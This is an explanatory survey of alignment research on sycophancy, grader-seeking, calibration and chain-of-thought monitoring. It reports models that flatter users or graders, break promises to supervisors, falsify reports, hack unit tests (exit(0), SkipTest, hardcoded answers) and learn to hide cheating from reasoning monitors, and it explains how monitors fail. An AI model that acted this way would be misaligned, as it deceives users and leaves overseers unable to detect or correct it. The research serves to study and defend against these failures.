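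Pleasing users can also remove warning signs from what they write. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied a mental health chatbot called Ash. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree produced 95% of the best-balanced method's gain in predicted return visits. Users showed fewer signs of distress when the chatbot sought their approval, but they wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that users were disclosing less, not feeling better, so an overseer who counted expressions of distress would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

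The balanced method combined 26 signals, including users' insights and complaints, and caused no statistically significant change in the signs of distress. In a live test of a model trained this way, more users returned and signs of therapeutic progress increased. However, the evidence on distress comes from simulations, and the live test did not measure clinical symptoms.

### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

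A third source of approval is an automated grader, such as a program that runs tests on a model's code. It is inexpensive to run and consistent, but it checks only what its designers specified. A model may learn good habits from it, or may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Both lead to the same results as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the other read the reverse. The documents never described how models respond, so there was no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers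 calculated

gap = (share using double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using double quotes when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. The documents have to describe conflicting preferences because a model given only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, since a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. When the researchers tried the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

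They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

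The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents stated | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

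The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended largely on what it thought would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also found a similar effect in two other models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

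Reward-seeking would also make the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after April 2025 harder to interpret. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that. Such a model could recognise a sycophancy test and pass it, but still flatter people when it thinks their approval will earn reward.

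## Stated confidence after training

Training on customers' ratings taught the shopping assistants to stop admitting when they didn't know whether a product had a feature. Overseers use admissions like these to decide what to check. A lawyer who receives 100 answers about case law and has time to verify 40 will start with those the model marked as doubtful. This works only if the model is wrong more often when it expresses doubt.

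Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. When a well-calibrated model gives many answers a confidence of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

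ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose the lawyer's model states 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence for the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident, but its stated confidence is still useful for finding errors. The 40 answers with lower confidence contain 18 of the 33 errors, while 40 answers picked at random would contain about 13.

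If the model instead stated 67% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 67 of the 100 answers are right. But the lawyer would not know which answers to check first. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one.

A model's confidence can mean what it writes, such as "I'm 90% sure", or the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Most users see only the written statement, but much of the research measures the probabilities.

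### Calibration before and after post-training

Imitation learning tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simple kind of miscalibration. If a model gave its more likely outputs too much probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that correction.

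Post-training, meaning all stages after imitation learning, has other objectives. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

Even so, the released model's probabilities were still informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

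Newer models show the same kind of loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, running the post-trained versions both with and without the chat format, which presents the question as a user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The table shows averages calculated from its results.

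| | Base models | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE of answer probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Training damaged calibration much more in some models than in others. The expected calibration error of the largest Llama model rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of the smallest Gemma model rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the base versions.

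Researchers disagree about which training stage harms calibration most. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributes the harm mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data.

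Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format, so the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because the researchers asked about all four options for each question. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that endorsed every option would score very badly.

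The models were also more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own. When the researchers presented the same answer as the user's, average stated confidence fell by 18 percentage points and calibration improved. This may seem surprising, since the models tend to flatter users. An overseer can use this result without retraining the model, by pasting its answer into a new conversation as the user's own and asking how likely it is to be right.

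### Why training favours confident answers

Reward models learn from raters to prefer assertive answers, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they favour high stated confidence whether the answer is good or bad. If "I'm 95% sure" adds reward to both right and wrong answers, a model maximises its reward by writing it every time. A single phrase can then mislead the reader, much as a persuasive argument for a wrong answer does.

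Grading answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam where students lose nothing by bluffing.

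For example, two models might each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One says "I don't know" 30 times and scores 70. The other guesses and scores about 76, with about 24 confident errors. A leaderboard ranks the second model higher, although a user who relies on its answers would probably prefer the first.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below a partly false answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

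Benchmark scores affect training indirectly, because developers choose methods and models that do well on them. Outcome-based reinforcement learning often builds the same incentive to guess into its reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration deteriorates because developers generally don't measure it. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for false statements would be enough while most of the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks score answers.

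### Penalties that make some guesses unprofitable

Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score of a guess is positive only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". With an 80% chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

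| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise no single model can do best under every penalty, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. A model given the threshold can adjust how readily it answers, and an evaluator can check whether it does by asking the same questions at several thresholds.

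Developers can use such penalties in training as well as in tests. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that uses a fixed penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected reward only when its confidence is above 50%. A hospital that wanted only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right would need a different penalty. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

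### Why the Brier score rewards truthful confidence

If a model states its confidence with each answer, readers can apply their own thresholds. To train this, the developer needs a reward that is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's true chance of being right. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. One of the best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

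Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p². If p is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives only 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

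*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the Brier-based reward is, after some rescaling, the average of the penalty-based reward over many hypothetical readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each reader uses an answer only if its stated confidence is above their threshold. A model loses reward when it overstates its confidence, because cautious readers act on answers they should have ignored, and when it understates its confidence, because readers ignore answers worth using.

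Some proper scoring rules don't work with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, which imitation learning uses, has no upper limit on its penalty for confident mistakes. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 50% gives an expected reward of 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which earns 0. Under the Brier-based reward, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, more than the deliberate mistake, which still earns 0.

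### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 examples. One copy received the usual reward for correct answers, and the other received the reward with the Brier score. They also tested both copies on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

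| | Base model | Usual reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The usual reward seems to improve calibration on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.37, the value in the table. The AUROC of 0.50 also fits a model that states certainty about nearly everything. The trained model's stated confidence would not have helped a reviewer find its errors.

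The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and made stated confidence informative, though far from perfect. With an AUROC of 0.69, a wrong answer would have higher confidence than a right one in nearly a third of comparisons, ignoring ties. The results were similar on mathematics problems, where the term lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7% and ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. To test how much the analysis mattered, the researchers asked the model trained with the usual reward to write one too, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the ECE of the model trained with the Brier term rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

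Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where ECE was still high, at 0.21. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. To improve calibration further, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

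### Recovering doubt that the model no longer states

A model can stop stating doubt and still carry information about which answers are likely to be wrong. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the usual reward stated near-certainty, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activations, stored almost independently of the confidence they state. Its method reads this information and steers the stated number to match.

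Further training can also restore some of the lost doubt. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a small Qwen3 model that had already undergone reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own correct solutions, reduced its expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.135. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained for calibration stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, which helps a reviewer with limited time decide what to check.

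An organisation that can't retrain a model can correct its stated confidence afterwards. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a task rating the emotional intensity of texts. A formula fitted to 1,000 labelled examples reduced the calibration error from 0.668 to 0.035. But a formula that only rescales confidence leaves the answers ranked in the same order, so it can't help a reviewer decide which ones to check first.

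### A sign that training can score against the truth

Whether a model's stated confidence remains useful to overseers after being trained on depends on the reward, although any such training seems to break Mowshowitz's rule against training on the tools used to inspect a model. A reward for sounding unsure would ruin stated confidence as a sign, because the model could earn it by hedging everywhere. A penalty for doubt would remove the hedges from right and wrong answers alike. The Brier score compares each statement of confidence with whether the answer was right, so a model can raise its expected reward only by choosing better answers or stating their chances of being right more accurately.

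This protection depends on the grader knowing the truth. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the grader accepts all of those along with 60% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 80% of the answers. If the model can't predict which answers will be accepted, it scores best by stating 80% confidence in each, which matches the grader's approval rate but overstates the model's 50% chance of being right. A scoring rule alone therefore can't fix training on human judgements when people often accept wrong answers.

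Training also needs a range of confidence levels to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning works with the values a model already produces, so if the model always states 95% or 100%, training can never reward a stated confidence of 60%. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model to use a suitable range of values before reinforcement learning begins.

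Many important questions have no answer key, so overseers have to hope that calibration learned on checkable questions carries over to the rest. The OpenAI checkpoints whose honesty depended on what they expected the grader to reward give some reason for caution. Developers can test whether calibration carries over by keeping some unfamiliar tasks with known answers out of training, and by including tasks that don't look like tests.

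## Penalising bad reasoning in the chain of thought

The Brier score protects stated confidence because the grader can compare each statement with the right answer, but a chain of thought has no right answer to compare it with. The simplest response to plans to cheat in a model's reasoning is to lower the model's reward whenever a monitor finds one, in the hope that a model that stops planning to cheat will also stop cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this at OpenAI.

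### Coding tasks with a loophole

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. In each task, the model received a partly written code repository with instructions to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code. The model alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file.

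During training, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the tasks. Mowshowitz identifies them as exit(0), which ends a program immediately and reports success, and SkipTest, which makes the testing software skip a test. The model also found hacks that worked only in particular tasks. In one task, it decompiled files containing the solution, which someone had left in place by accident. The team manually fixed the bugs that allowed the two general hacks, and the hacking rate fell sharply after each fix.

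The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Reading the model's reasoning helped it so much that a version shown only the model's actions caught almost nothing that the full version missed. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one because the stronger one often stated its plans, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and the monitor could understand such a statement without having to judge the program.

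Mowshowitz wonders why the monitor that saw only actions did not do better against hacks as crude as exit(0). OpenAI expects that monitor's disadvantage to grow as models do more complicated work, since a deliberate bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code.

### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. To isolate the effect of this penalty, they had the monitor read only the reasoning in these runs.

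At first, the model trained with the penalty completed more tasks honestly than the one trained without it, without cheating more. With further training, it learned to cheat without triggering the monitor. It still cheated less than the unpenalised model, but the monitor missed almost all of its cheating. Mowshowitz adds that both models eventually completed fewer tasks honestly.

The researchers could measure the hidden cheating because they had built a task with a known hack that was easy to detect in the code. Without such a check, they could have mistaken the fall in warnings for a fall in cheating.

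OpenAI notes that the model could cheat in this way only because the monitor did not see its actions. A monitor that also read the code might have caught some of these hacks. The result therefore shows that a penalty makes the reasoning unreliable as evidence, but not that the cheating had become undetectable. The team also tried leaving the monitor out of training and using it afterwards to discard suspicious attempts, which did not help much.

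### The effect in open models

OpenAI used models and tasks that outsiders cannot inspect, but other researchers have reproduced the effect with open models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced it in two settings, in one of which the model could earn reward only by cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give detailed figures for a task modelled on OpenAI's.

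The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to solve short Python problems. Each problem had three tests, but the model saw only two and earned 1 point for passing both. A program counted as a hack if it passed those two and failed the third, for example because the model had written in the expected answers. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B acted as the monitor. It read the problem and the chain of thought, then added 1 point if it saw no intention to hack and subtracted 1 if it did. Before this training, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a few examples of hacks to make sure it would try them.

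The table shows averages over three runs near the end of training. In the last column, the reward depended on all three tests but not on the monitor.

| | Reward for two tests | Reward for two tests and the monitor's verdict | Reward for all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that hacked | 95.7% | 72.0% | 7.0% |
| Programs that passed all three tests | 3.3% | 25.4% | 78.3% |
| Monitor's accuracy | 92.5% | 28.5% | 92.1% |

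The penalty reduced hacking by 24 percentage points and raised honest success by 22, but it also made the monitor almost useless. With the penalty, the monitor was right about 28.5% of the programs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 28.0%, because that was the share of programs that were not hacks.

The number of hacks that escaped the monitor therefore rose. Without the penalty, the monitor misjudged 7.5 of every 100 programs, so at most 7.5 hacks per 100 programs can have escaped it. In a follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) picked out a model that had learned to conceal its hacks under similar training, and found that the monitor caught 1.4% of them. If the detection rate was the same in the penalised runs, about 71 of every 100 programs in those runs would be hacks that escaped, more than nine times as many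 as without the penalty.

The rewards explain why this happened. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and never triggers the monitor. It earns p points from the tests on average and 1 from the monitor, or p + 1 in total. A hack always earns 1 point from the tests. If the monitor catches it with probability q, it earns 1 − 2q from the monitor on average, or 2 − 2q in total. Hacking therefore pays better than honesty when

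q < (1 − p)/2

Before training, the model solved about 69% of the problems. At that success rate, hacking earns more reward on average than honest work only if the monitor catches fewer than about 15% of hacks. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 45%. While the monitor still catches most hacks, the penalty pushes the model towards honest work, and in these runs hacking declined over roughly the first 400 steps. But training also reinforces any change in the reasoning that lowers the detection rate. Once that rate is close to zero, a hack earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt on every problem, and the model did go back to hacking.

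### OpenAI's advice and the monitorability tax

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of their most capable models. It accepted that light pressure had produced a better model in its own experiments, but warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. Because unfiltered reasoning may contain things that a company doesn't want to show its users, OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up what they see, while leaving the original alone.

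A developer who follows this advice gives up the improvement that the penalty would have brought, but keeps reasoning that reveals misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues coined the term "monitorability tax" for this loss. In the Python experiment, the tax would be the 22 points of honest success that the penalty added.

That is a large sacrifice only if the developer has no better remedy. Rewarding all three tests raised honest success by 75 points and left the monitor accurate. Developers often cannot write a perfect test, but a monitor kept out of the reward can at least help them find the loopholes that matter most.

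OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* later used the term "tax" to mean extra computation rather than a loss of performance. A smaller model that reasons at length can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run.

Not everyone accepts a general rule against such training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, though it accepts that this partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses simple probability to describe the trade-off, assuming that training removes every misaligned model that the monitor would catch and changes nothing else.

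Suppose a training method has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, an 80% chance of producing a misaligned model that the monitor catches, and a 10% chance of producing a misaligned model that it misses. Penalising the models that get caught removes the 80%. The chance of an aligned model rises from 10% to 50%, but so does the chance of an undetected misaligned one. For a developer who would never have released a model that failed the check, the penalty replaces a detected failure with a 50% chance of an undetected one. The result would be better if training made most of the caught models aligned, as advocates of such training hope.

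In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its plans out of its chain of thought even if no one had penalised it for stating them there.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Penalties and rewards for reasoning text have not always made it less informative. In some experiments, the reasoning stayed readable despite considerable pressure. In 2026, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the outcome before training begins. They split the total reward into two parts:

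R = R_output + R_text

The output reward depends only on the final answer or action, for instance on whether the code passes its tests. It influences the computation behind the chain of thought, because the model has to do whatever produces a high-scoring output. The text reward, such as a monitor's penalty, depends only on what the chain of thought says, so it influences which words the model writes there. The framework predicts problems when words that satisfy the text reward can't describe a computation that satisfies the output reward.

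Kaufmann and colleagues call the two rewards aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do work that also improves its output. Their example is process supervision, in which the developer rewards sound steps in a derivation and penalises flawed ones. A model that writes sound steps is more likely to reach the right answer, so training encourages it to keep using the reasoning it displays. They expect this to make the chain of thought more informative.

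The rewards are orthogonal if some text earns a high text reward and also accurately describes a computation that earns a high output reward. For example, suppose a developer rewards a model for reasoning in capital letters. If the model intends to cheat on its tests, it can write that plan in capitals, and a monitor can read it as easily as before.

The rewards for the output and the chain of thought conflict when no chain of thought can both describe the reasoning behind a high-scoring output and score well itself. This happens when a developer penalises any mention of a hack but still rewards the hack. To earn both rewards, the model has to use the hack and leave it out of its chain of thought.

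The DeepMind researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In the first, the model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about coins. In the second, the model put a backdoor (a hidden security flaw) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers tried several text rewards on each task and classified each reward in advance. Monitorability fell sharply under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. One in-conflict reward, a length penalty in the coin task, led the model to abbreviate so heavily that readers could not be sure what it was tracking.

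In-conflict rewards were also harder for the models to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, which takes a lot of pressure to overcome. This difficulty may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm, since training could have ended before the model learned to satisfy both rewards.

Another experiment by Anwar and colleagues suggests that this difficulty depends on the model's ability. They had models solve simple equations, and rewarded them both for right answers and for reasoning that made a monitor expect a wrong answer. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to mislead the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, because it needed the steps it was no longer writing down. A model with 7 billion parameters could mislead the monitor almost completely without a similar loss of accuracy.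 The experiment compared only two small models on one easy task, but it suggests that models' natural resistance to in-conflict rewards may weaken as they become able to do more work without writing it out.

### Where the classification is hard to apply

The framework describes how training might spoil a chain of thought that is assumed to be transparent at the start. It is meant mainly for tasks where the model needs to reason in writing, but many hacks require no such reasoning. In a mathematics task by Anwar and colleagues, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The model eventually hacked 99% of the time, and the monitor's accuracy was only 32%, although no part of the reward depended on the reasoning and so there was no text reward to conflict with the rest. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* likewise finds that grading outputs alone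 can make reasoning less revealing.

The model also barely needed written reasoning in the Python task. Before training, it solved 69.4% of the problems with a chain of thought and 68.4% without one, so it could write almost anything in its chain of thought with little effect on its score. The task is therefore a poor guide to difficult problems, where a misleading chain of thought would be more likely to hurt performance.

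A developer also has to know which behaviour the output reward actually rewards. OpenAI's researchers presumably meant their tests to reward only working code. If the tests had done so, a penalty for planning to cheat would have been harmless, since a model could write working code, describe it truthfully and receive both rewards. The penalty conflicted with the tests only because they also passed code that cheated. Developers can usually close a loophole they know about, but if they don't know about it, they will classify the penalty as safe. The chain of thought is one of the best places to discover such loopholes, and a mistaken penalty would make them harder to find there.

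Even when the loophole is known, the category can depend on how hard the problem is. In the Python task, a correct program with honest reasoning earned full marks from both the tests and the monitor, so the two rewards were compatible on problems the model could solve. On problems it couldn't solve, they were in conflict, because hacking was the only way to pass the tests. This fits a finding by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, that including easier problems in training reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. Their model wrote no chain of thought, so the result concerns how often it cheated, not whether its reasoning revealed the cheating.

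The strength of a reward also matters, because a limit on length conflicts with the output reward only if it leaves too little room for the necessary steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, and an AI judge scored the completeness and legibility of its reasoning from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, a modest loss compared with the collapse in the coin task. A developer can't classify length penalties as a group, and may need a trial run to find out how strong a particular penalty can be before it does damage.

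Training with the same reward can lead to different outcomes. When Anwar and colleagues used a Llama model as the monitor in the mathematics task, with a prompt that described the loophole, hacking stayed low in two of three runs. In the third, the model hacked on nearly every problem and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. A developer can use the framework to identify a risky penalty, but not to predict which of these results they will get.

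### Checking whether a penalty has worked

The monitor's score is a poor way to tell whether the penalty has changed the model's behaviour. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a small Llama model on Python problems with a similar loophole. The easiest hack was to write the visible test's answer into the program, which the model could do without working anything out. They therefore penalised the model for settling on its final program early in its reasoning. They ran two versions of the penalty three times each.

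By the end of training, the median score on the penalised measure was zero in all six runs, but the share of programs that hacked ranged from 9% to 94%. Each version of the penalty produced both low and high rates, in runs that differed only in their random seed. The researchers could distinguish the runs because they had kept some tests hidden from the model and out of the reward.

A monitor's accuracy before training also doesn't reliably predict how well it will suppress hacking when used in training. Wong and colleagues penalised a small Qwen model for writing programs that a monitor judged to be hacks. Some of their monitors were real, and others were simulated by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random in a fixed share of cases. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate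 before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because, unlike random ones, they follow a pattern.

In their experiments with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack scored 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though only about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. These figures are consistent with a penalty of 3 points. If that was the penalty, and false alarms stayed as common, hacking would again score higher on average than honest attempts once the monitor caught fewer than 75% of hacks. Wong and colleagues found that larger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but the model also learned to evade them more often.

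Some penalties have worked well. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor trained on whether models had cheated in their code. When the researchers used it as a penalty in a long training run, cheating ended at 0.0%, compared with 50.9% under a penalty based on the model's reports about itself. Honest solutions reached only 21.3%, so the model had mostly stopped cheating without learning to solve the problems, but this was still higher than the 12.5% under the self-report penalty.

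The same researchers also trained a model against a much simpler monitor based on word frequencies. This monitor's AUROC for separating cheating programs from honest ones fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240, far worse than guessing. By then, 46% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheating. The *HACKTRACE* monitor, which had played no part in that run, flagged 96% of the cheating programs. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports a similar result for reasoning, where probes of the model's internal activations still detected most hacks after the model had learned to fool the monitor that read its text. A developer who uses one monitor as a penalty therefore has good reason to keep a different one out of training.

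Once a model has learned to hide its hacks, further training can undo some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues took the model whose hacks the monitor almost always missed and, without using the monitor, rewarded it for reasoning that made its output easier to predict. The share of programs that hacked fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

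## Reasoning that changes when only the answer is graded

OpenAI advised developers not to reward or penalise the chain of thought, because penalising it teaches a model to hide its plans. But grading only the output can still change the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both and the output depends on the reasoning before it. This happened in several experiments, sometimes to the point where a monitor could learn little from the reasoning. When OpenAI measured two of its own large training runs in 2025, it found almost no such damage.

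### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

An early research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, introduced the term "feedback spillover" for a change in the chain of thought caused by rewarding only the output. Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues developed the idea in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), which describes two ways it can happen.

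In parametric spillover, a habit that a model learns for its outputs carries over to its reasoning. If training makes a model less likely to mention a shortcut in its answers, the same changes to its parameters can make it less likely to mention the shortcut anywhere.

Conditional spillover occurs because a model's output tends to follow from its reasoning. Suppose a model loses 1 point whenever it admits to a shortcut in its output. It does so 60% of the time when its reasoning mentions the shortcut and 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't. Attempts whose reasoning omits the shortcut then lose 0.5 points less on average, so training makes such reasoning more common, even though no grader reads it.

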